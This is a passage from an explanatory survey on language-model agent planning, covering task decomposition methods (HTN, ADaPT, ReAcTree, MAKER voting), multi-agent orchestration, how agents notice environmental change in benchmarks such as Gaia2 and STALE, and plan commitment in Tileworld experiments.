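- A *task network* is a pair (T, ψ), where T is a finite set of tasks and ψ is a set of constraints on them, such as which task comes first.
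- A *method* pairs a compound task with a task network that can replace it.

The planner starts with a state and a list of tasks. *Task Modifiers for HTN Planning and Acting* (2022) defines a solution recursively, which amounts to the following procedure.

1. If the first task on the list is primitive and possible in the current state, the planner adds it to the plan and computes the resulting state.
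2. If the first task is compound, the planner chooses a method and puts the method's smaller tasks in its place.
3. The planner repeats these steps until the list is empty.

A compound task can have several methods, which are different ways to split it into subtasks. The planner checks each method's preconditions to find those that apply, and may try more than one to find the best, according to *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026).

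The following example uses a household goal from Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, with invented methods.

| Compound task | Precondition | Smaller tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Put a clean mug on the desk | None | Get a mug; clean the mug; put the mug on the desk |
| Get a mug | The agent knows where a mug is | Walk there; pick up the mug |
| Clean the mug | The agent is holding the mug | Walk to the sink; wash the mug |
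| Put the mug on the desk | The agent is holding the mug | Walk to the desk; put down the mug |

If the agent knows that a mug is on the countertop, the planner returns six actions, from walking to the countertop to putting the mug down. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes this kind of decomposition as a tree, with primitive tasks as the leaves and compound tasks as the internal nodes.

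The plan depends on the quality of the methods. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that the planner looks for actions that accomplish the initial tasks, whereas a classical planner looks for actions that reach a goal state. So if the engineer had left washing out of the first method, the planner would return a valid plan for putting a dirty mug on the desk. The planner also fails when no method applies. If the agent has no record of where any mug is, it can't use the only method for getting one, and an engineer has to write another method for searching the room.

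### Planning first, step by step, or after a failure

A language model can suggest looking for a mug in the cabinet without a method written by an engineer, because its training data includes plenty of text about where people keep them. Prasad and colleagues compared three ways of using this ability.

The first way is to plan every task before starting any of them. The agent lists three tasks (find a mug, clean it, put it on the desk) and attempts them in order. The list is fixed, so if the agent can't find a mug, the whole run fails.

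The second approach is to decide one step at a time, as ReAct does. If the countertop is empty, the agent can try the cabinet. It never has to write down a task tree, but it has to keep track of the whole plan while choosing each action.

The third, which Prasad and colleagues introduced as ADaPT, is to split a task only when the agent fails at it. An executor, which works like ReAct, first attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, a planner breaks the task into a short list, usually of three to five smaller tasks, and joins them with AND or OR. The executor attempts each of these, and the planner splits any that fail, down to a maximum depth. The mug task could produce this tree:

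- Put a clean mug on the desk (the executor fails, so the planner splits it with AND)
  - Find a mug (the executor fails again, so the planner splits it with OR)
    - Find a mug on the countertop
    - Find a mug in the cabinet
  - Clean the mug
  - Put the mug on the desk

The schemes also differ in how they handle dependencies and decide that a task is complete.

| | Plan first | One step at a time | Split after failure |
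|---|---|---|---|
| Task tree | One level, fixed at the start | None required | Grows wherever the executor fails |
| Dependencies | The order of the list | In the model's reasoning | AND requires every task, in order; OR stops at the first success |
| Completion test | The executor reports success on every task | The executor reports success on the whole goal | The executor reports on each task, and AND or OR combines the reports |

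Prasad and colleagues tested the schemes with GPT-3.5 in three text environments: the household game ALFWorld, the simulated online shop WebShop, and TextCraft, a game they built around Minecraft recipes whose ingredients the agent often has to craft first.

| Success rate | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Plan first | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
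| Split after failure | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Planning first helped with recipes but hurt in the shop, probably because a recipe's parts are predictable and search results are not. ADaPT did best in all three environments. Retrying the whole task with ReAct used a comparable number of model calls but reached only 47.8% on ALFWorld, so extra attempts alone don't explain ADaPT's lead. ADaPT also split harder tasks more deeply, averaging 1.9 levels for recipes of depth two and 2.8 for recipes of depth three.

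ADaPT's main weakness is that it relies on the executor to report its own failures. If the executor wrongly reports failure, the agent plans unnecessarily, but if it wrongly reports success, the agent never splits a task that needed splitting. Prasad and colleagues found that the reports closely matched the true results in their environments, but they acknowledged that language models can evaluate their own work poorly. Waiting for failure can also cause lasting harm outside a game, because a failed attempt may have changed something the agent can't restore.

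### ReAcTree: letting the agent decide when to split

*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent split a task without first failing at it. It extends ReAct's set of actions and thoughts, A ∪ L, to A ∪ L ∪ E, where E is the set of decisions to expand the tree. Each decision consists of a list of sub-goals and a rule for combining them. Each sub-goal goes to a new agent node with its own context, and that node can act, reason or expand the tree further.

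Sub-goals can be combined by three rules. A *sequence* runs them in order and fails as soon as one fails, while a *fallback* tries them in order until one succeeds. These two work like ADaPT's AND and OR. The third rule, *parallel*, runs every sub-goal one after another, despite its name, and takes a majority vote on whether the group succeeded. This vote is a weak completion test for some goals, since an agent that has placed two of three required objects would count the group as a success.

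An agent node stops when it declares success, declares failure or reaches its limit on decisions. In the mug example, the top node could immediately create a sequence of three sub-goals, and the node for finding a mug could create a fallback that searches the countertop first, then the cabinet if the mug isn't there.

Choi and colleagues tested ReAcTree on 100 household tasks in which the agent saw only part of its surroundings. They also tested a shared memory that recorded where agents had seen movable objects. The table gives the share of tasks completed with four of the seven models they used.

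| Model | ReAct | ReAcTree | ReAct with shared memory | ReAcTree with shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8% | 21% | 16% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 30% | 32% | 33% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 18% | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26% | 48% | 31% | 61% |

Splitting alone gave the larger LLaMA model only two more percentage points, but splitting with shared memory gave it 25. Separate contexts keep each node focused on its own sub-goal, but they also hide what other nodes have found. Without shared memory, a node looking for juice may search a fridge that another node has already opened.

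### The arithmetic of long chains

A correct decomposition can still produce a run too long to complete reliably. If each step succeeds with probability p and a run needs n steps, the chance that every step succeeds is pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, all 100 steps of a 100-step run succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

This calculation assumes that the chance of an error at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others, and that any error ruins the run. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes will do better than 37%.

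An agent can improve its odds by making three independent attempts at each step and taking the majority answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, the majority is right when all three attempts are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.99 this is 0.9997, and 0.9997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97. Tripling the number of attempts therefore raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 97%.

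| Steps | One attempt per step | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | 5% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Three attempts by the same model usually share the same training, prompt and information about the environment. If the prompt is ambiguous or the state is out of date, all three can make the same mistake, and voting won't catch it. Later steps can also go wrong because the model's earlier mistakes are part of its input.

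Extra attempts help less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose each attempt still fails 1% of the time, but a fraction c of those failures comes from a shared cause that makes all three attempts fail together, while the rest are independent. The success rate over 100 steps falls from 97% to about 88% if c is one tenth, and to about 60% if c is one half. If every failure has a shared cause, the success rate returns to 37% and the extra attempts don't help.

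### The million-step experiment

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used very small tasks and voting to complete a much longer chain of steps. Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

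Their system, MAKER, has three parts.

1. **Small tasks.** Each model call handles one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. **Voting.** The system samples answers to the same step until one is *k* votes ahead of every other.
3. **Discarding suspicious answers.** The system rejects answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often indicate confused reasoning.

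If a correct answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the correct answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). When p is 99.9%, roughly the reliability that Meyerson and colleagues saw for shorter answers, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps correctly. Requiring a lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long runs need few extra votes per step.

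Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model, with k = 3. The system completed the puzzle without an error. It needed over three million model responses because every step required at least three.

Even in this uniform puzzle, errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was higher, although discarding suspicious answers reduced it. One step needed 18 votes before the correct answer won. The wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed for it include two separate samples in which the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and proposed the same illegal move.

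The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt gave a two-rule strategy: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Every step therefore had one correct answer, the full state fitted in a short prompt, and the system could compare votes by exact match. The shop agent's letter to its supplier has none of these advantages, since there are many good letters and no two samples are likely to match word for word.

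Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution rather than the ability to devise a strategy, and that a short program could solve the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment, they had agents also propose ways to split the task and vote on them. That system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% success. Arithmetic also has exact answers, so it remains unclear how far the approach extends to open-ended work.

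### Orchestrators and workers

A developer can also divide tasks among several agents. In the most common design, an *orchestrator* splits the goal, gives each part to a *worker* and combines the results. Workers can run at the same time, each with a context window for its own part. But they share information through messages, which are shorter than the full record and can leave out something another worker needs.

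In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the computing budgets. The table shows the results for the orchestrator design, averaged across models. The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

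| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The financial tasks divided naturally into parts that workers could complete without waiting for one another. In one example, a worker studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

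The steps in a crafting task have to happen in order. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the diorite in the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The multi-agent version had one worker look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two workers added nothing, because looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. On these tasks, all four multi-agent designs did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

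Checking the workers' output also mattered. When agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without checking them, the success rate averaged 37.0% across all benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. The orchestrator design averaged 46.3%, so losses on other benchmarks offset its large gains in finance.

An orchestrator and its workers also took more turns than a single agent, averaging 27.7 compared with 7.2, and achieved about a third as much success per token. Because the average success rates were almost equal, this implies they used roughly three times as many tokens. That is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' statement that all designs used the same number of reasoning tokens, unless they counted messages between agents separately.

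*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in application development with different numbers of agents. Use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total use kept rising beyond that. The number of agents with the lowest use per agent doesn't necessarily have the lowest total use. In a hypothetical example, eight agents using 50,000 tokens each would use 400,000 in total, while four using 70,000 each would use 280,000.

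### Do stronger models need less imposed decomposition?

One objection to all these designs is that they compensate for weak models. A stronger model could split the goal and keep track of the parts itself, without a planner or orchestrator. Guo and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train planning into models, which is consistent with this objection.

Kim and colleagues' results partly support the objection. Their most robust finding was that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In software engineering, where the average single agent scored above 45%, all four multi-agent designs did slightly worse. The command-line tasks also show that adding agents doesn't always help when a single agent scores below 45%. The software engineering and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so small differences between designs are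 uncertain.

In the experiments on decomposition within a run, by contrast, the stronger models benefited more from the structure. With shared memory, ReAcTree improved on ReAct by 14 percentage points with the smaller LLaMA model and 25 with the larger one. For the two Qwen models, the gains were 24 and 30 points. ADaPT gave GPT-4 a gain of up to 37 points, compared with up to 15 for the weaker LLaMA-2.

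These findings are compatible because a strong model can benefit from splitting a hard task but gain nothing from extra agents on a task it already handles well. The comparisons leave the newest models largely untested. Choi and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Kim and colleagues' main experiments stop at GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because Kim and colleagues matched the budgets, they also did not test what happens when a developer adds agents to use more computation on a problem.

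Stronger models will probably still need decomposition, but only for longer tasks. If a model's reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can complete 100 steps without voting about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, its success rate falls to 37% unless it can also find and correct its own errors.

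## How does an agent notice that its environment has changed?

An agent can correct a mistake or adapt its plan only if it notices that the environment no longer matches its state. In the four-step loop, the agent notices a change in the first step, sₜ = update(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and chooses a response in the later steps. An agent that fails after a change may have missed the change or responded badly to it, and many tests record only the failure.

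### Static and dynamic environments

In a *static* environment, such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, nothing changes unless the agent acts. *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* (Dannenhauer, 2016) defines a *dynamic* environment as one where changes also occur independently of the agent's actions. A shop is dynamic because customers buy things whatever the agent does.

An agent has to watch for both kinds of change, because its own actions can fail. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes two errors. In a false transition, the agent believes an action succeeded when it did not, so it may then type into the wrong web page. In a missed transition, the agent doesn't notice that something has changed.

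Environments also differ in whether they change while the agent reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls an environment *synchronous* if it doesn't change until the agent acts. A *real-time* environment updates after every interval Δ, with the agent's action if it has chosen one by then and without one otherwise. If Δ is always long enough for the agent to finish, the two kinds behave identically.

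A dynamic environment can still be synchronous. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, the agent doesn't control customers' purchases. But as *ARE* (2025) points out, time advances only when the agent acts, and news of purchases arrives in a batch each simulated morning. The benchmark tests whether the agent can keep track of customers, but the agent can't lose a sale by thinking for too long.

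### Checking and notification

An agent can learn of a change by checking for it or by receiving a notification. Every check takes time and tokens, and the agent misses any change that is undone before the next check.

An agent that checks every T hours takes T/2 hours on average to notice a change. If each check costs c, changes occur at a rate of λ per hour, and each unnoticed change costs h per hour, the total cost per hour is roughly c/T + λhT/2 when changes are rare. This cost is lowest at T = √(2c/(λh)). In an invented example, the shop agent pays 2 cents to check a supplier's price list, the prices change once every 240 hours, and using an old price costs 10 cents an hour. The best interval is √(2 × 2 × 240 / 10) ≈ 9.8 hours. Checking every hour would cost about five times as much overall.

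An agent rarely knows how often its environment changes, and it may not know how much time has passed. *ChronoState* (2026) notes that agents that ignore the time between turns rely too heavily on old information or repeat tool calls unnecessarily.

The timing of an observation also matters. An agent that operates a computer through its screen may click a link and look again before the page has finished loading. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls this a *premature* observation, while a *late* one leaves the agent idle. An action is *stale* if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid when the agent carries it out, for example because a pop-up has covered the button. To address these problems, the paper has the harness control when the agent looks. For repeated tasks, *PreAct* (2026) stores a program for each task and checks the live screen before each of the program's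 actions.

Notifications use few resources while nothing is happening, but someone has to decide in advance which events trigger them. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a Meta benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, a notification policy specifies these events. Its default setting reports high-priority events and filters out minor ones. The harness delivers waiting notifications just before each call to the model, so if a message arrives while the model is reasoning, the model doesn't receive it until the next call.

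A notification may also indicate only that something has changed, so the agent has to find out what. Many agents, including OpenAI's dots, therefore use both methods.

### Comparing observations with expectations

To notice a change, an agent needs something to compare a new observation with. Goal-driven agents use an expectation derived from their plan. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) distinguishes five kinds of expectation about the environment. As before, pre(a) stands for the preconditions of action a, and a⁺ for the facts it adds.

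- **Immediate:** the effects of the last action hold, and so do the preconditions of the next one.
- **State:** the whole observed state matches the one the agent predicted by applying each action's effects to the starting state.
- **Informed:** the accumulated effects of the agent's own actions still hold. The agent ignores facts that its actions have not affected.
- **Regression:** everything the rest of the plan needs is true. The agent works backwards from the goal g, with Rₙ = g and Rᵢ₋₁ = (Rᵢ \ aᵢ⁺) ∪ pre(aᵢ).
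- **Goldilocks:** the agent works backwards in the same way, but starts from the accumulated effects of the whole plan instead of the goal.

This example extends one from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues. An agent has to leave two beacons lit. It plans to light beacon 1, open a gate, walk through it into a field, walk to beacon 2 and light that. Beacon 2 must have power before the agent can light it. The table shows which expectations would flag each of four possible changes when the agent has just walked through the gate.

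| Change | Threatens the goal? | Immediate | State | Informed | Regression | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent turns off beacon 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beacon 2 loses power | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The gate blows shut behind the agent | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mud appears away from the route | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Immediate expectations miss the first change because lighting beacon 1 was not the agent's last action. An agent that relied on them could finish its plan with only one beacon lit. State expectations flag every change, including mud the agent will never reach. Informed expectations miss the power cut because beacon 2 had power from the start, so the agent would find out only when it failed to light the beacon.

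Only regression gives the right answer for all four changes. The remaining actions need beacon 1 to be lit, the agent to be in the field and beacon 2 to have power, so the agent checks only those three facts. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, regression requires the least sensing of the four methods that cover more than the last action, and state expectations require the most.

But regression needs a complete plan and an explicit goal. Hierarchical task network planners start from tasks, so an agent using one knows its plan but not its goal. Goldilocks expectations suit such an agent, but they cause false alarms such as the one about the gate, because the agent can't tell which of its actions' effects still matter.

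An agent should allow some tolerance when it compares a numeric reading with the value it expected. For example, if it has 40 to 42 litres of fuel and plans to use 5, it should expect to have 35 to 37 left, so a reading of 36 is normal and a reading of 30 is a discrepancy.

A discrepancy can also come from the agent itself. If a car stops much sooner than its controller predicted, the road may be unusual or the controller's model of the brakes may be wrong. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a sixth kind of expectation, which concerns the agent's own reasoning. The agent expects to be able to explain any discrepancy it finds, and if it can't, it should check its model of the world.

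All these methods assume that the agent has a formal model of its actions. A language-model agent usually doesn't, so it infers the expected results from its context. The Codex harness, for instance, records a command's expected output only if the model includes it in its reasoning.

### Why a discrepancy may not be a problem

*Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a roommate who unexpectedly plays loud music. Someone studying for an exam and someone doing laundry both notice the same discrepancy, but it is a problem only for the person studying because their goals differ.

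Under their definition, a discrepancy is a problem if the agent must remove it to achieve one of its goals and can explain it by a cause that the agent did not intend. This is a demanding standard. If the student could study in a library instead, the music would not strictly count as a problem, even though she would have to spend time walking there.

An agent may notice something unexpected without needing a new goal. In one simulation, an underwater vehicle has to clear mines from two areas of a shipping lane. On its way there, it finds an unexpected mine outside the lane and ignores it because no ship will pass that way. It later finds another mine inside the lane, between the two areas, and adopts a new goal of removing it.

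The second mine is a problem for the ships, but it doesn't stop the vehicle from clearing its two areas and returning home, which were its only listed goals. The vehicle recognises the problem because engineers had written a pattern that treats unexpected mines in the lane as problems.

### Gaia2: events that arrive during the work

Gaia2, which Meta first released in September 2025, tests language-model agents in an environment that changes in real time. It has 1,120 scenarios built around 12 phone apps, such as email, calendar and shopping, with 101 tools in total. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a friend may reply or a deadline may pass before the agent has decided what to do.

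Two groups of scenarios concern change most directly. *Adaptability* scenarios require the agent to adjust its work after an event. In one, the user plans to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. *Time* scenarios require the agent to act within a set period, for example by ordering a cab if nobody has answered a message after three minutes. The table compares these with *Execution* scenarios, which require a long series of changes in the right order.

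| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% |

More reasoning doubled GPT-5's success on Adaptability and reduced its success on Time to zero. When Froger and colleagues removed the delay caused by generating text, GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4% on Time, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out the right actions in about a third of these scenarios but was too slow to carry them out in time. Slowness doesn't explain its failures in the other two thirds, although some of those scenarios required several actions at once, which the harness could not fully support.

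The Adaptability scores are a less direct measure of noticing, because the harness put important notifications straight into the model's input and agents often didn't have to check for them. The scoring compares the changes an agent made with the correct ones and doesn't penalise it for reading more or less than it needed. An agent that overlooked the friend's message would therefore fail in the same way as one that misunderstood it.

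Gaia2 also has *Noise* scenarios, which add random tool failures and irrelevant events such as spam emails. An agent that treated every discrepancy as a problem would do badly in them. GPT-5 with high reasoning succeeded in 35.4% of them, but the score doesn't separate failures caused by distracting events from those caused by broken tools.

These models all date from 2025, so the table probably understates what current agents can do. Parts of the benchmark were still difficult in August 2026, when *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) described certain groups of scenarios as the farthest from saturation for frontier systems. The wording is ambiguous but seems to refer to Time, Noise and a group that tests collaboration between agents. Newer models also struggle when other agents share their environment. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests conflict between agents using computers, neither Claude Opus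 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol passed more than about a third of the tasks in any category. Agents can fail such tasks for many reasons besides not noticing what another agent has done.

### When longer reasoning makes an agent miss changes

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of slow reasoning in three simple games. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road with moving cars; in Snake, it collects food that soon disappears; and in Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. Each game advances after a fixed number of tokens whether or not the agent has chosen a move. If it hasn't, the game uses a default move, such as continuing in the same direction.

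The study compared three designs based on DeepSeek models. A reactive agent reasons briefly and chooses a move at every step. A planning agent reasons at length about one observation and produces a series of moves. AgileThinker, the design the study introduces, runs both in parallel. Its reactive part sees the latest observation and can read the planning part's unfinished reasoning. The table shows average scores across the games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score any agent achieved.

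| Tokens per game step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent was the best of the three when it had plenty of time and by far the worst when it didn't. In one game of Snake, it based its plan on a position the snake had already left, and the plan steered the snake into a wall. The reactive agent had up-to-date information throughout, but its reasoning was shallow. With 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 on the easy games to 0.15 on the hard ones.

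These games are called "real-time", but they move slowly. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, generating 4,000 tokens took about three minutes and generating 32,000 took about 25 minutes. The planning agent could not keep up even with a car that moved once every three minutes. Faster hardware would help, but if the environment also sped up, the agent would still reason about an old observation.

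Schneider and colleagues tested whether new observations help if they arrive while the agent is still reasoning. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game. Usually, the model sees a new observation only after it acts. In their version, the harness inserts each observation into the model's reasoning as soon as the game produces it, so the model can revise its decision before acting.

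The benefit of adding observations during reasoning depended on the speed of the game. When Snake advanced every 200 tokens, the main obstacle was old information, and adding observations raised the average reward from 0.56 to 0.94 on the types of task used in training. When it advanced every 100 tokens, the reward rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. The model was still receiving fresh information but apparently couldn't make good use of it. The main obstacle at this speed was learning to respond in time, and training that began with a slow game and gradually sped it up raised the reward to 0.90.

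They also separated failures caused by bad moves from those caused by acting too late. They tested models on a Frogger task that the models had not trained on and that updated every 50 tokens. A model trained in a game that paused until it acted lost every round by acting too late. A model that had to act after a fixed amount of reasoning never lost that way, but it lost 75.8% of rounds through bad moves. The full method won 69.3% of rounds, lost 19.0% by acting too late and lost 11.7% through bad moves.

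An agent that acts late may have seen the car and still been deciding where to go, so a late action doesn't prove that it failed to notice. The study also covers only one small model in simple games, but it shows that giving an agent new information promptly and teaching it to use that information are separate engineering problems.

### Benchmarks of out-of-date beliefs

An agent can also fail even when it has plenty of time, if it keeps relying on a fact that is no longer true. Several 2026 benchmarks test this, and they differ in how much they help the agent notice the change.

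*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent notices and acts on a change when the evidence is already in its context or memory. In each of the benchmark's 400 everyday scenarios, new information conflicts with an older memory, often implicitly. Each scenario has three questions, which test in turn whether the model recognises that the old belief is out of date, rejects a question that assumes the old belief, and applies the new information without a reminder. For example, if a user who usually cycles to work mentions a broken leg, a model could correctly answer a question about the leg and still suggest a cycling route the next morning.

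Chao and colleagues found that models often accepted out-of-date assumptions in a user's question. They also had trouble recognising that a change in one part of a user's life could invalidate other memories. In both cases, the models already had the new information but failed to work out its consequences. *Always-On Agents* (2026) objects that STALE doesn't test whether an agent refrains from making a tool call based on an old value, which matters because a wrong payment is harder to undo than a wrong suggestion.

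*ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) spreads evidence across conversations and files that can contradict one another. Its 12 scenarios contain 337 evaluation rounds and 45 updates, some of which invalidate earlier conclusions. The agent therefore has to notice new information and decide which source to believe, and a wrong answer could result from failing at either task.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) isolates a change in the middle of a run more cleanly. It turns 40 HotpotQA questions into folders of documents and alters a fact, such as a date or a name, before the agent reads it. As soon as the agent reads the altered text, the software restores the original. The agent's context now contains a statement that matched the file when the agent read it but no longer does, and an agent that doesn't reread the file will probably answer incorrectly.

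The experiment has two versions, one with no warning and one in which the next tool output includes a warning that the file has changed. An agent that gets no warning has no reason to suspect a change, so an error shows only that it didn't recheck the file. The warning identifies the file but not its new contents, so the agent still has to open it. An error after the warning is a failure to respond to a reported change. Few of the other benchmarks separate these two failures so clearly.

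Outside such experiments, agents often get no warning and have to decide what to check. *BlindToChange* (2026), which studies facts that have changed since a model's training, found that models check whether a person still holds a position more often than whether that person is still alive. This is a sensible way to save effort, since people change jobs more often than they die, but an agent that recommends a dead expert has still failed. Telling an agent to verify every fact it relies on would prevent such failures but would require many unnecessary searches.

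Past success can make an agent less likely to check whether its environment has changed. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents used a tool whose interface had changed since an earlier task, for example through a renamed field. They could find the current documentation with one search. Agents without the earlier experience often said they would check it, but one experienced agent wrote, "I already know the format from the previous search." Even when experienced agents had not looked up the old documentation during the earlier task, their first attempt to write data used the old field in 61% of runs.

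The agents that recovered were those that read back what they had stored. Reading back covers half of an immediate expectation by checking that the last action had the intended effect. It takes only one more tool call and works well for a renamed field, because the mistake shows up in the result of that action. The check would not reveal that someone had since turned off the first beacon.

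## When should an agent keep, repair or abandon its plan?

Reconsidering a plan takes time and computation that an agent could spend acting, but an agent that never reconsiders may keep working on a plan that can no longer succeed. Thinking for longer doesn't resolve this conflict because, as Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out, the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions.

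An agent's commitment, or how long it keeps to a plan, determines the extent of each drawback. Researchers measured the effects of commitment in a simulated world in the 1990s, and researchers have recently examined similar questions in language-model agents.

### Tileworld and the bold and cautious agents

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a grid world that changes unpredictably. The robot avoids obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear while it works, at rates the researcher sets. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best strategy for deciding when to reason would depend largely on the environment, and Tileworld let them vary each separately.

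Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of Tileworld. Simari and Parsons describe this version in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*. It has no tiles, so the agent scores by reaching a hole. The agent always knows where the holes are, and it makes correct plans for reaching one hole at a time. These simplifications remove most sources of error other than the timing of the agent's decisions.

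A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders after every action. Kinny and Georgeff found that an agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge later ran bold and cautious agents on a 20 by 20 grid. They varied *dynamism*, the number of steps the world advances for each step the agent takes, and *planning cost* (p), the number of time steps the agent needs to make a plan. They measured *effectiveness* as the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved.

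Planning time matters so much because a cautious agent plans before each move, while a bold agent plans once for the whole route. If planning takes p steps, the bold agent reaches a hole ten squares away in p + 10 steps, and the cautious agent takes 10(p + 1).

| Planning cost | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| 1 | 11 steps | 20 steps |
| 2 | 12 steps | 30 steps |
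| 4 | 14 steps | 50 steps |

Holes in these experiments lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world's clock. At a dynamism of 28, that gives the agent about 9 to 34 of its own steps. With a planning cost of 4, the cautious agent could never reach a new hole ten squares away before it vanished, while a bold agent that set out at once usually could. In the experiments, the cautious agent's performance suffered most when the planning cost was high.

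When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent was more effective above a dynamism of about 28. The bold agent's lead is surprising, because the cautious agent lost no time by reconsidering. The cautious agent may have fallen behind because it kept turning toward nearer holes, which wasted steps it had already taken.

### Commitment in faster worlds

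Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* replicated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's work in a richer Tileworld that gave the agent more to deliberate about. The agent also had to refuel and stockpile tiles, and it earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape.

Pollack's agents controlled their reasoning by *filtering*, which means ignoring new options that conflict with existing goals unless they seem important enough to override the filter. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed agent stopped to assess every change it perceived. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination.

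The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was not large. The table gives the t-statistic for some of the rates. This statistic compares the difference between the two agents with the variation between trials, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

| Rate of change | t-statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 3.15 |
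| 10 | 5.73 |
| 20 | 7.00 |
| 30 | 4.91 |
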